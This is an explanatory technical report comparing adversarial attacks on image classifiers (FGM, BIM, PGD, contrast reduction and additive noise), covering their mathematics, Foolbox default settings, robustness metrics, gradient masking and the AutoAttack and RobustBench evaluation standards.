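# Gradient-Based and Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks: FGM, BIM and PGD Compared with Contrast Reduction and Additive Noise

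## What the attacker knows, what it may change and how success is counted

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model mislabels it. An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an input. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the example of VGG-19, an object-recognition network that might correctly label a photograph "tiger cat" but switch to "bus" after a particular slight change to the pixels. Engineers worry about such errors in systems like self-driving cars and face recognition. Researchers also use the attacks to measure a model's robustness, one measure being the size of the change that makes the model fail.

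This report compares six attacks. The fast gradient method (FGM), the basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) all use the gradient of the model's error to decide which way to change each pixel. Contrast reduction fades the image towards grey. Repeated additive Gaussian noise and repeated additive uniform noise add random changes to the image and try again if the model's label stays the same. The first three attacks generally succeed with much smaller changes than the other three. Two separate facts could explain this difference. Contrast reduction and noise have no gradient to work from, and they also make almost no use of the model's answers.

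### From pixels to a label

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, or three for each pixel in a colour image. The network passes the list through a series of layers, and the last layer has one output for each class. The output with the highest value indicates the network's decision (Khalid, Hanif and Shafique, 2021, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*). The raw outputs are called class scores, or logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. The label is only the name of the class with the highest score, so an image that the network rates 51% cat and one that it rates 99% cat both come back as "cat".

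The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on a given image. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, which is close to zero when the network is confidently right and large when it is confidently wrong. Training involves computing how the loss depends on each of the network's weights and adjusting the weights to reduce it. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss depends on each pixel. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Computing it takes one forward pass, which turns the image into scores, and one backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the loss back to the pixels.

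Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, express the principle behind gradient-based attacks as a linear approximation. For an image x with correct label ℓ, a loss L and a small change δ,

L(x + δ, ℓ) ≈ L(x, ℓ) + δ · ∇L(x, ℓ)

where ∇L is the gradient with respect to x, and the dot means "multiply pixel by pixel and add up". Someone who has the gradient can therefore work out which small changes raise the loss fastest before trying any of them.

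A classifier with three pixels is small enough to check by hand. It computes the score w·x + b, with weights w = (2, −1, 2) and offset b = −1.7, and it has two labels, one for scores above zero and one for scores below. Its input is the image x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.5), which it labels correctly with the score

2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 − 1.7 = 0.6

The label changes when the score falls below zero. Raising the first or third pixel by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, and raising the second by 0.1 subtracts 0.1, so the gradient of the score is w. Unlike a deep network's gradient, it is the same for every image. The two-class cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)), is 0.44 here, and its gradient is roughly (−0.71, 0.35, −0.71), or −0.35 times w. An attacker can therefore raise the loss by darkening the first and third pixels and brightening the second.

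The change δ = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.1) gives the new image (0.6, 0.5, 0.4), which has a score of −0.2 and gets the wrong label. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.28, but it actually rises by 0.36. The score is linear but the loss is curved, so the approximation is accurate only for small steps.

### Levels of access

Brendel and colleagues sort attacks by the information they use. The older terms "white-box" and "black-box" are vaguer. For Khalid and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full access to the trained network and a black-box attacker has access only to the network's input and output, but "output" can mean a full list of scores or a single word, and the difference is important.

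Gradient-based attacks such as FGM, BIM and PGD require the attacker to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. In practice, the attacker needs a copy of the network to do this. For the three-pixel classifier, this attacker knows that the weights w are (2, −1, 2).

Score-based attacks need the probabilities or logits that the model returns, which they essentially use to estimate the gradient. An attacker who sees only the score of the three-pixel classifier can raise each pixel by 0.01 in turn, see the score change by 0.02, −0.01 and 0.02, and recover w exactly with three extra queries. The same method works on larger images but takes one extra query per pixel, or 784 for a 28 × 28 greyscale image. None of the six attacks is score-based.

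Decision-based attacks use only the model's final label. The attacker who nudged each pixel by 0.01 would have received the same label every time and learned almost nothing about w. Brendel and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case because deployed systems rarely reveal their scores. Some do reveal part of them. Clarifai's image-recognition service, which they attacked, returned a confidence score for each class it identified, though not for all possible classes. Brendel and colleagues withheld these scores from their attack to keep the test strict.

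Transfer-based attacks need no access to the target's internals, including its gradients. The attacker trains a substitute model on the same or similar data, makes adversarial examples on it with any gradient-based method, and then presents them to the target. This requires suitable data and a good enough substitute, and it relies on the empirical finding that adversarial examples made on one model often fool another. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define transferability in these terms and say that the field still has no standard way to evaluate such attacks, which may bias published comparisons.

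These levels are nested, except for the substitute model, which is a workaround. Anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can read off the label. A researcher with a complete copy of a network can therefore run all six attacks on it and compare them directly, even though an outsider could run only three.

### Where noise and contrast reduction fit

These six attacks are usually found in Foolbox, a Python library for generating adversarial examples and comparing the robustness of models. Rauber and colleagues built it because published attacks often came without code, or in several versions that differed in the details. The library gives models from the popular machine-learning frameworks a common interface, so the same attack code can run on any of them. A user supplies a model, a distance measure and a criterion for success (by default, any wrong label counts),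 and picks an attack.

The 2017 report on the Foolbox library lists contrast reduction and additive noise in its section on decision-based attacks, next to far more elaborate methods. A later index of Foolbox puts them under the same heading, and papers that use the library have kept the label. Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested networks built from low-power approximate arithmetic against all six attacks. They list FGM, BIM and PGD as "gradient" and the other three as "decision".

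Contrast reduction and repeated additive noise are decision-based only in the sense that they need neither gradients nor scores. Brendel and colleagues discuss a close relative, a search outward from the image along a random direction, which they call naive. They write that it "can qualify" as decision-based, but that it needs changes orders of magnitude larger than those of typical attacks in the other categories. Khalid and colleagues describe the category more narrowly. In their account, a decision-based attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then reduces the alteration step by step while keeping the image misclassified. Contrast reduction and repeated noise don't work this way, so they would fall outside the narrower category.

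Contrast reduction and additive noise make less use of the label than other decision-based attacks do. In Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks*, which documents an older version of the library, the contrast attack lowers the contrast "until the image is misclassified", and the noise attacks raise the strength of the noise in the same way. The program uses the label only to decide when to stop, not to choose the direction of the next attempt. Contrast reduction always moves towards the same grey, and each draw of random noise is independent of the earlier ones. If the user fixes the size of the contrast change in advance, the program doesn't need the model's output. An adaptive label-only attack, such as the Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, has the same access but uses each answer to choose the next query. The documentation for CleverHans, another library of attacks, describes plain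 noise as a weak attack that "just picks a random point in the attacker's action space".

For each attack, the table below gives the norms (ways of measuring the change) listed by both Siddique and Hoque and the current Foolbox documentation, and the number of passes through the model under the library's default settings. The counts leave out the final forward pass that checks whether a finished image fools the model, except for repeated noise, which uses the model only for such checks.

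| Attack | Information needed from the model | Norms | Passes per image at default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | Gradient at the clean image | L2, L∞ | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| BIM | Gradient at every step | L2, L∞ | 10 forward, 10 backward |
| PGD | Gradient at every step | L2, L∞ | 50 forward and 50 backward in L2; 40 and 40 in L∞ |
| Contrast reduction | None at a fixed size; the label when searching for the smallest change | L2 | None at a fixed size; about 15 forward with a binary search, up to about 1,000 with a linear search |
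| Repeated Gaussian noise | The label, as a signal to stop | L2 | Up to 100 forward, plus one on the clean image |
| Repeated uniform noise | The label, as a signal to stop | L2, L∞ | Up to 100 forward, plus one on the clean image |

At these default settings, PGD and repeated noise each take about 80 to 100 passes, so if PGD does far better, extra computation is not the reason. But the defaults are conventions, and people change them. A tutorial for SecML, another security-testing library, runs the L2 form of PGD for 100 steps, twice Foolbox's default.

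### The size of a change

Any classifier will fail if an attacker may replace the whole image, so an attack's success rate means little without a limit on the change. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε. The size of the change is measured with a norm, a rule that turns the list of pixel changes into a single number.

The L2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value. For the change δ = (−0.2, 0.2, −0.1) from the three-pixel example, the L2 norm is √(0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.3 and the L∞ norm is 0.2, so the change is within an L∞ budget of 0.2 but over an L2 budget of 0.2. The difference is much larger on real images because the L2 norm adds up over all the pixels. Shifting every pixel of a 28 × 28 image by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8,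 so a budget of 0.5 means little unless the norm is stated.

The measured size of a change also depends on the pixel scale. Some papers use whole numbers from 0 to 255 for brightness and others use fractions from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.1 on the second scale is 25.5 on the first. Rauber and colleagues remove this difference by dividing by the width of the allowed range. The first distance they list is the mean squared distance, which is the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values, so figures in that unit look tiny beside L2 budgets.

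Pixel values also have a fixed range, and the program clips any value that an attack pushes outside it. Clipping can make a change smaller than its nominal size. For example, if the maximum is 1, adding 0.3 to the first pixel of x = (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) gives 1.1, which the program clips to 1, so the change shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. This affects random noise in particular, since many images contain large areas of pure black or white, where about half of the random changes point out of range. Foolbox therefore offers "clipping-aware" versions of the L2 noise attacks, which rescale the noise so that it has the intended size after clipping. Ordinary noise at the same stated budget can end up smaller, which puts it at a disadvantage when attacks are compared.

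### Counting success

Two measures of success are common, and they need not add up to 100%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still labels correctly after the attack. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a network labels 980 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 490 of those. The robust accuracy is 49%, and the attack success rate is 490 out of 980, or 50%. A paper might also report the drop from 98% to 49% as an "accuracy loss" of 49 percentage points.

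The gap is small for a good network and grows as clean accuracy falls. With 810 correct images out of 1,000 and the same 490 spoiled, the robust accuracy is 32% and the success rate is 60%. Siddique and Hoque count over all test images. Their algorithm counts an attack as successful whenever the label after the attack is wrong, divides the total by the size of the test set and subtracts the result from one, so an image that the network got wrong from the start also counts as a success. Their exact network is right on 98% of clean images and therefore has a "robustness" of 98% at a budget of zero. The sample code in *Examples*, a guide to Foolbox, likewise computes robust accuracy as one minus the average success at each budget.

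Both figures presuppose a fixed budget: choose ε, run the attack and count the errors. The alternative is to look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image and report a typical size. Rauber and colleagues prefer this. They define a model's robustness as the average, over many images, of the smallest adversarial change:

ρ(x) = the minimum of d(x, x + δ) over all δ for which x + δ is adversarial

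where d is the chosen distance. Brendel and colleagues report a median instead, of the squared L2 norm divided by the number of pixel values. One set of smallest changes contains the answer for every budget. If three correctly labelled images have smallest changes of 0.05, 0.12 and 0.30, the robust accuracy on those three is two thirds at a budget of 0.1 and one third at 0.2. Going the other way takes a separate run of the attack for each budget. Noise or contrast reduction at a fixed size also has a quirk here: it tests changes of one size only, so it can miss an error that a milder version of the same change would have caused.

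An attack can show only that a model is weak, not that it is robust. Rauber and colleagues admit that the smallest change that fools a realistic network is close to impossible to compute, and every practical attack is a heuristic that may miss an adversarial example that exists. Robust accuracy under one attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, and the smallest change the attack finds is an upper limit on the true minimum. Rauber and colleagues recommend running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found for each image.

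Readers cannot tell from an attack's name which kind of test a paper ran. In the 2017 version of Foolbox, even the one-step gradient attack searched for the smallest step that worked. The current version runs FGM at a size the user sets. Of its three contrast-reduction attacks, one applies a change of a given size and the other two search for the smallest that works. Rauber and colleagues ask anyone who publishes results to state the version number, the distance measure, the criterion and any non-default settings.

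## The gradient attacks: one step with FGM, many steps with BIM and PGD

All three gradient attacks start from the linear approximation in the previous section, by which a small change δ raises the loss by about δ · ∇L(x, ℓ). FGM chooses the δ that makes this product as large as the budget allows and moves the image in one step. BIM and PGD take a short step, compute a new gradient and repeat, because the approximation generally gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point.

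### One step: FGM

Let g stand for the gradient ∇L(x, ℓ). The best δ depends on the norm. With an L2 budget, δ may point in any direction as long as its Euclidean length is at most ε. The product δ · g is the length of δ times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between them, so it is largest when δ points the same way as g and uses the whole budget:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

According to the approximation, this raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂.

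With an L∞ budget, each pixel may move by up to ε whatever the other pixels do. Pixel i adds δᵢgᵢ to the total, which is largest when the pixel moves the full distance in the direction given by its own gradient entry:

δ = ε · sign(g)

Here "sign" gives +1 for a positive entry, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. The predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient entries. This form moves a pixel that barely affects the loss as far as one that affects it strongly, while the L2 form moves each pixel in proportion to its effect.

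The L∞ form came first. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Earlier researchers had found adversarial examples with L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine that was reliable but slow, whereas FGSM needs only one forward and one backward pass. The L2 form does not use the sign of the gradient, so it is called FGM, as Pal and Vidal (2020) explain in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*.

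Both forms are easy to check on the three-pixel classifier from the previous section, which has weights w = (2, −1, 2) and gives the image (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) a score of 0.6. The gradient of its loss is −0.35 times w. FGM either normalises this gradient or takes its sign, so the factor 0.35 doesn't affect the step.

- In L2, the step is ε times (−0.67, 0.33, −0.67). The length of w is 3, so the score falls by 3ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.6/3 = 0.2.
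- In L∞, the step is ε times (−1, 1, −1). The absolute weights add up to 5, so the score falls by 5ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.6/5 = 0.12.

Any larger budget changes the label. Each solution is best only in its own norm. The L∞ change that just reaches the boundary has a Euclidean length of 0.208, which is more than 0.2. The L2 change moves the first and third pixels by 0.133, which is more than 0.12.

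FGM finds the worst change the budget allows on this classifier because the score is linear. The classifier is a small logistic regression model, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that FGSM is exact for logistic regression. They trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Pal and Vidal extend the point to classifiers whose boundary is straight near the image. They treat attack and defence as a game and prove that, under this assumption, no attack within the L2 budget does better than FGM against any defence that adds its own change to the input. They also ran experiments on small networks trained to separate pairs of classes. On handwritten digits with no defence, average accuracy was 53.3% under FGM and 71.9% under PGD, so the one-step attack was much stronger. But these figures are for "approximate accuracy", and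 the game judges success on a linear approximation of the classifier. This favours FGM, which is derived from the same approximation, so the result is not evidence that FGM beats PGD on the labels a network actually assigns.

### Many small steps: BIM and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced BIM as a "straightforward" extension of FGSM: apply it several times with a small step, and after each step clip any pixel that has moved more than ε from its clean value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that this is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimising a function within limits. (It counts as descent because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) They started it from a random point within the budget.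 In current usage, BIM starts from the clean image and PGD usually starts from a random point. The rest of the procedure is the same:

```
start:   x₀ = x                               (BIM)
         x₀ = x + a random change within ε    (PGD)

repeat N times:
    g = gradient of L(xₜ, ℓ) with respect to the pixels
    u = sign(g) for L∞,  or  g / ‖g‖₂ for L2
    d = (xₜ + α · u) − x
    L∞:  limit every entry of d to the range −ε to ε
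    L2:  if ‖d‖₂ > ε, replace d with ε · d / ‖d‖₂
    xₜ₊₁ = x + d, with every pixel clipped to its valid range
```

The step size is α, and d is the total change from the clean image. The two lines that limit d are the projection, which replaces a change that exceeds the budget with the nearest allowed one. For example, the change (0.3, 0, 0.4) has a Euclidean (L2) length of 0.5. With an L2 budget of 0.25, the projection halves every entry and gives (0.15, 0, 0.2). With an L∞ budget of 0.25, it reduces each entry above 0.25 to 0.25 and gives (0.25, 0, 0.25).

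Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, so N steps take N times as much computation as FGM. Running the attack from R random starts multiplies that by R. The largest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on handwritten digits used 100 steps and 20 starts, or 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes per image. A program can avoid some of these passes by stopping as soon as the label changes.

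### What iteration gains on a curved loss

Iteration helps when the gradient changes direction within the perturbation budget. On a linear classifier, every step of BIM points the same way, so the attack ends at the same image as FGM after more computation.

Take a classifier with two pixels, where a and b are the changes to them, and suppose that its score near some image is

0.3 − a − 0.2b + 4ab

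As before, the label changes when the score falls below zero. The gradient of the score is (−1 + 4b, −0.2 + 4a). At the clean image this is (−1, −0.2), so raising either pixel lowers the score. But the last term makes it costly to raise both at once. As soon as a is above 0.05, raising b makes the score go up. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, FGSM takes a single step of 0.3 and BIM takes steps of 0.1:

| Attack | Change (a, b) | Score |
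|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0) | 0.30 |
| FGSM | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.30 |
| BIM, step 1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.22 |
| BIM, step 2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.10 |
| BIM, step 3 | (0.3, −0.1) | −0.10 |

FGSM uses its whole budget in one step and leaves the score unchanged. BIM's first step also moves the second pixel in the wrong direction, but BIM then recomputes the gradient and reverses that pixel's direction.

Whether a real network's loss curves this much depends on the budget and on how the network was trained. Mądry and colleagues found that for small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD. One-step attacks do worst on networks trained to resist them. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that training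 a large network against one-step attacks makes it robust to those attacks but leaves it vulnerable to multi-step ones. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) explains that training can make the loss near each image so curved that a linear approximation of it is useless. FGSM then steps in the wrong direction and fails, even though the network is still vulnerable.

A related effect is "label leaking", in which a trained network classifies adversarial images more accurately than clean ones. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change in the same simple way every time, so the network can learn to recognise the change and infer the label from it. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained with FGSM at large budgets, and the resulting networks had no robustness to PGD.

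PGD starts from a random point because a curved loss can have many peaks within the budget, and BIM always climbs the one that the clean image leads to. To see how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at different peaks, about as far apart as random points, but the peaks had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks. They acknowledged that a few isolated higher peaks could exist that PGD would be unlikely to find.

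Running the attack from several starting points can still help when the runs reach similar losses, because an image close to the decision boundary may need only slightly more loss to change its label. On the digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained to be robust, accuracy was 93.2% after one 40-step run and 90.4% after 20 runs.

### Default settings and how far they reach

The names BIM and PGD don't specify the number of steps or the step size, so the table below lists the current defaults in Foolbox and the settings from the papers that introduced the attacks. The last column is the number of steps times the step size, which is the length of the longest path the image can travel.

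| Setting | Steps | Step size | Start | Longest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox BIM, L2 and L∞ | 10 | 0.2ε | Clean image | 2ε |
| Foolbox PGD, L∞ | 40 | ε/30 | Random | 1.33ε |
| Foolbox PGD, L2 | 50 | 0.025ε | Random | 1.25ε |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε = 16 out of 255 | 20 | ε/16 | Clean image | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits, ε = 0.3 | 40 | ε/30 | Random | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, training | 7 | ε/4 | Random | 1.75ε |
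| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, hardest PGD test | 20 | ε/4 | Random | 5ε |

Foolbox's L∞ PGD copies the settings Mądry and colleagues used for digits and scales them to the user's budget. Kurakin and colleagues chose their number of steps so that the image could reach the edge of the budget with a manageable amount of computation. Starting from a clean image, steps totalling 1.25ε are enough to reach it.

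From a random start, 40 steps of ε/30 may not be enough to move every pixel to its best value. In L∞, the random start can put a pixel anywhere from ε below its clean value to ε above it. A pixel that starts at the lower edge of this range has to travel 2ε to reach the upper edge, but the 40 steps move it only 1.33ε. If the loss is linear, the random start is uniform and the limits of the pixel range don't interfere, a third of the pixels start too far away to reach the best edge. The average final change is 8/9 of ε in the right direction, so PGD lowers the score by 89% as much as BIM does. On the three-pixel classifier, the score falls by an average of 4.44ε instead of 5ε. BIM reaches the boundary with a budget of 0.12, and PGD needs about 0.135 on average.

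The L2 version has a similar problem. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so a random start uses almost the whole budget on a direction that is unrelated to the gradient and almost always nearly perpendicular to the best one. The 50 steps then turn the perturbation about 58 of the 90 degrees toward the best direction, which on a linear classifier gives about 84% of BIM's effect. BIM starts from the original input, reaches the full budget after five steps and has five left for corrections.

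With these defaults, PGD does not necessarily beat BIM. Its smaller steps follow a curved loss more closely and its random start may lead to a better peak, but its path is shorter and it starts from a poor position. Which matters more depends on the network. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, ran Foolbox's attacks on a large undefended network that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. FGSM succeeded on 95.08% of images, BIM on 99.37% and PGD on 99.27%. The gap between BIM and PGD is too small to rank them, and with both so close to 100%, there was little room for a larger one. More steps, larger steps or several random starts would remove PGD's disadvantage.

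A paper that reports "PGD" results from an older version of Foolbox may have used BIM with smaller steps. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which documents such a version, lists a PGD attack that has no random start by default and describes it as "also known as" BIM. A separate attack had the random start. BIM and PGD differed only in their defaults, which were ten steps of 0.05 for BIM and 40 of 0.01 for PGD. Both had an initial budget of 0.3 and, by default, searched for the smallest budget that worked, adjusting the step size along with it.

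Comparisons are also unreliable when the budgets differ. In *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Podder and Ghosh (2024) used another library to attack a small network for handwritten digits and reported accuracies of 10% under FGSM, 2% under BIM and 1.35% under PGD. However, their table of image quality shows that PGD changed the images much more. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure on which lower values mean more distortion, was about 22.5 decibels for FGSM and BIM and 13.5 for PGD. This nine-decibel gap means that PGD's changes were about 2.8 times as large in L2, which alone could explain why PGD lowered accuracy more than BIM did.

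### The founding experiments

The three papers that introduced these attacks used different networks, images and perturbation budgets, so their results can't be compared directly. They still show how researchers came to distrust one-step tests.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples exist because deep networks behave too much like linear models, in which many tiny changes to the pixels add up to one large change in the output. Many people at the time blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity instead. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, FGSM changes the output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays the same. Goodfellow and colleagues cited the success of FGSM, which is based on a linear approximation, as evidence for their explanation.

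Goodfellow and colleagues ran most of their tests on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, FGSM made a simple linear classifier get 99.9% of the images wrong. A maxout network, a kind of deep network that is piecewise linear, got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional maxout network got 87.15% wrong at ε = 0.1, but the pixels had been rescaled first, so this ε is not comparable with the one for MNIST. Changing pixels by a quarter of the brightness range is a large change for a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it for MNIST because its pixels are nearly all black or white, so people can still read the digits.

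They also tried adversarial training, which cut the maxout network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained networks on images with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate was 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. But the adversarially trained network had trained against FGSM, and given what later papers found about one-step training, we can't infer much from the 17.9% about how it would have done under BIM or PGD.

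Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a network that Google had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran each attack on all 50,000 validation images with budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. Even at ε = 2, FGSM halved the share of images that the network labelled correctly. Accuracy then changed little until about ε = 32, after which it slowly fell to almost zero, but by then people couldn't recognise the images either. BIM did better than FGSM below about ε = 48 and stopped improving above that.

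They give exact figures only for smaller samples of 102 images, which they drew for a separate test of printed photographs:

| Budget (out of 255) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 26.5% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 28.4% |

BIM is ahead in every row, but with so few images each figure could be off by up to about nine points. Each figure also comes from a fresh random sample, which is probably why BIM seems to do more damage at ε = 4 than at ε = 16.

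Kurakin and colleagues printed the altered images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to the network. This weakened BIM more than FGSM. At ε = 16, accuracy under FGSM stayed about the same, at 36.4%, but accuracy under BIM rose from 28.4% to 49.0%. They suggest that BIM makes subtler changes, which printing and photography destroy more easily. Digital blur, noise or JPEG compression could also undo 80% to 90% of the iterative attacks' successes, but changes in brightness and contrast undid less than 5% for FGSM and BIM. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* adds that multi-step examples transfer somewhat less well to other networks. BIM is therefore stronger when the attacker has the network and can feed it exact pixel values, and FGSM can be the better choice otherwise.

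Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train robust networks. They described robustness as two opposing optimisation problems. The attacker looks for the change to an image that raises the loss most, and the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low. PGD approximately solves the first problem. During training, they replaced each image with a version perturbed by PGD and then adjusted the weights as usual.

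On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinary network from 99.2% to 6.4%. For the networks that had trained on PGD images, accuracy was:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, shorter run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, longest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |

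An evaluation that used only FGSM would have overstated the CIFAR-10 network's robustness by more than ten percentage points. Mądry and colleagues cite a more extreme case, another group's paper that reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.7. No classifier can be that robust, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

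### How PGD goes wrong

For some years, most papers on defences relied on PGD to test them, and many of those defences later failed against stronger attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the failures to ordinary faults in how PGD runs.

The simplest mistake is to stop too early. In the CIFAR-10 results above, going from 7 to 20 steps lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. But Croce and Hein call it misleading to judge an attack by its number of steps. They found that the loss usually stops rising after a few steps unless the steps are extremely small. Extremely small steps didn't give better results in the end.

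A fixed step size also causes problems because the best size varies from one network to another, and plain PGD doesn't adjust it when the loss stops rising. If the step is too large, the image overshoots the maximum of the loss and bounces between the edges of the budget. If it is too small, the image may not move far enough, as with the random starts in Foolbox.

The third fault is that the cross-entropy loss can saturate, meaning that it becomes almost flat when the network is almost certain of the right answer. If we multiply the weights and offset of the three-pixel classifier by 1,000, its score for the example image goes from 0.6 to 600, but every image keeps its label, so the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before. The gradient of its loss now contains the factor e^(−600), or about 10^(−261). The 32-bit numbers that most networks use can't represent anything that small, so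 the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack doesn't change the image. This is a simple form of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead to them.

Croce and Hein found the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Their improved version of PGD, still using cross-entropy, lowered the network's accuracy only to 79.67%, while their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. In a separate test, they divided the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD, and this change alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the network's robustness.

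### AutoAttack and RobustBench

To avoid these faults, Croce and Hein first designed Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets its own step size. It starts with a step size of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved for some time, it halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. Each step also adds part of the previous movement. The user chooses only the number of steps, and each step takes the same amount of computation as in PGD.

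They also replaced cross-entropy with the "difference of logits ratio". For logits z and correct label ℓ, it is

DLR = −(z_ℓ − the highest other logit) / (the highest logit − the third highest)

If the logits are 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, this loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so scaling up the logits doesn't protect a network from the attack.

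Changing the loss reduced accuracy more than the automatic step size did. Croce and Hein compared six versions of PGD with APGD on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy, the networks' average accuracy was 54.84% under the version of PGD that was most often the strongest and 54.00% under APGD. When APGD used the new loss, the average fell to 48.53%.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

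- APGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- APGD with a version of the new loss that pushes the image towards a chosen wrong class, for 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
- FAB, a gradient-based attack that looks for the smallest change that works, also with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, a score-based random search that uses no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

According to Lorenz and colleagues, the standard version gives each attack only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. A very robust image can still go through 1,000 steps of APGD alone, compared with 40 for Foolbox's default PGD.

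Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers on defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. Robust accuracy fell only slightly for the networks of Mądry and colleagues, from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% for a CIFAR-10 version and from 89.62% to 88.50% for the MNIST network. On the MNIST network, Square Attack alone, which uses only the network's output scores, reduced robust accuracy to 88.56%, while either version of APGD, which has full access to the gradients, reduced it to 90.57%.

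AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers launched in 2020. The ranking's most widely reported table uses CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. Because any fixed test can miss weaknesses, the paper that presents the ranking, *RobustBench*, also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. According to the project's description, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, the aim is to list the best known robust accuracy for each model, whichever kind of attack produced it.

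The scores have risen slowly. The strongest CIFAR-10 network at this budget in Croce and Hein's study had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. In late 2020, the leader on an early version of the RobustBench website had a robust accuracy of 65.87% and a clean accuracy of 91.10%. A copy of the table from about 2024, on the page *Initial Query*, lists 71.07%, 70.69% and 69.71% for the top three networks, with the 59.53% network down in 32nd place. The leader in that copy still failed on almost three images in ten, either because it mislabelled the original image or because AutoAttack changed the image enough to fool it.

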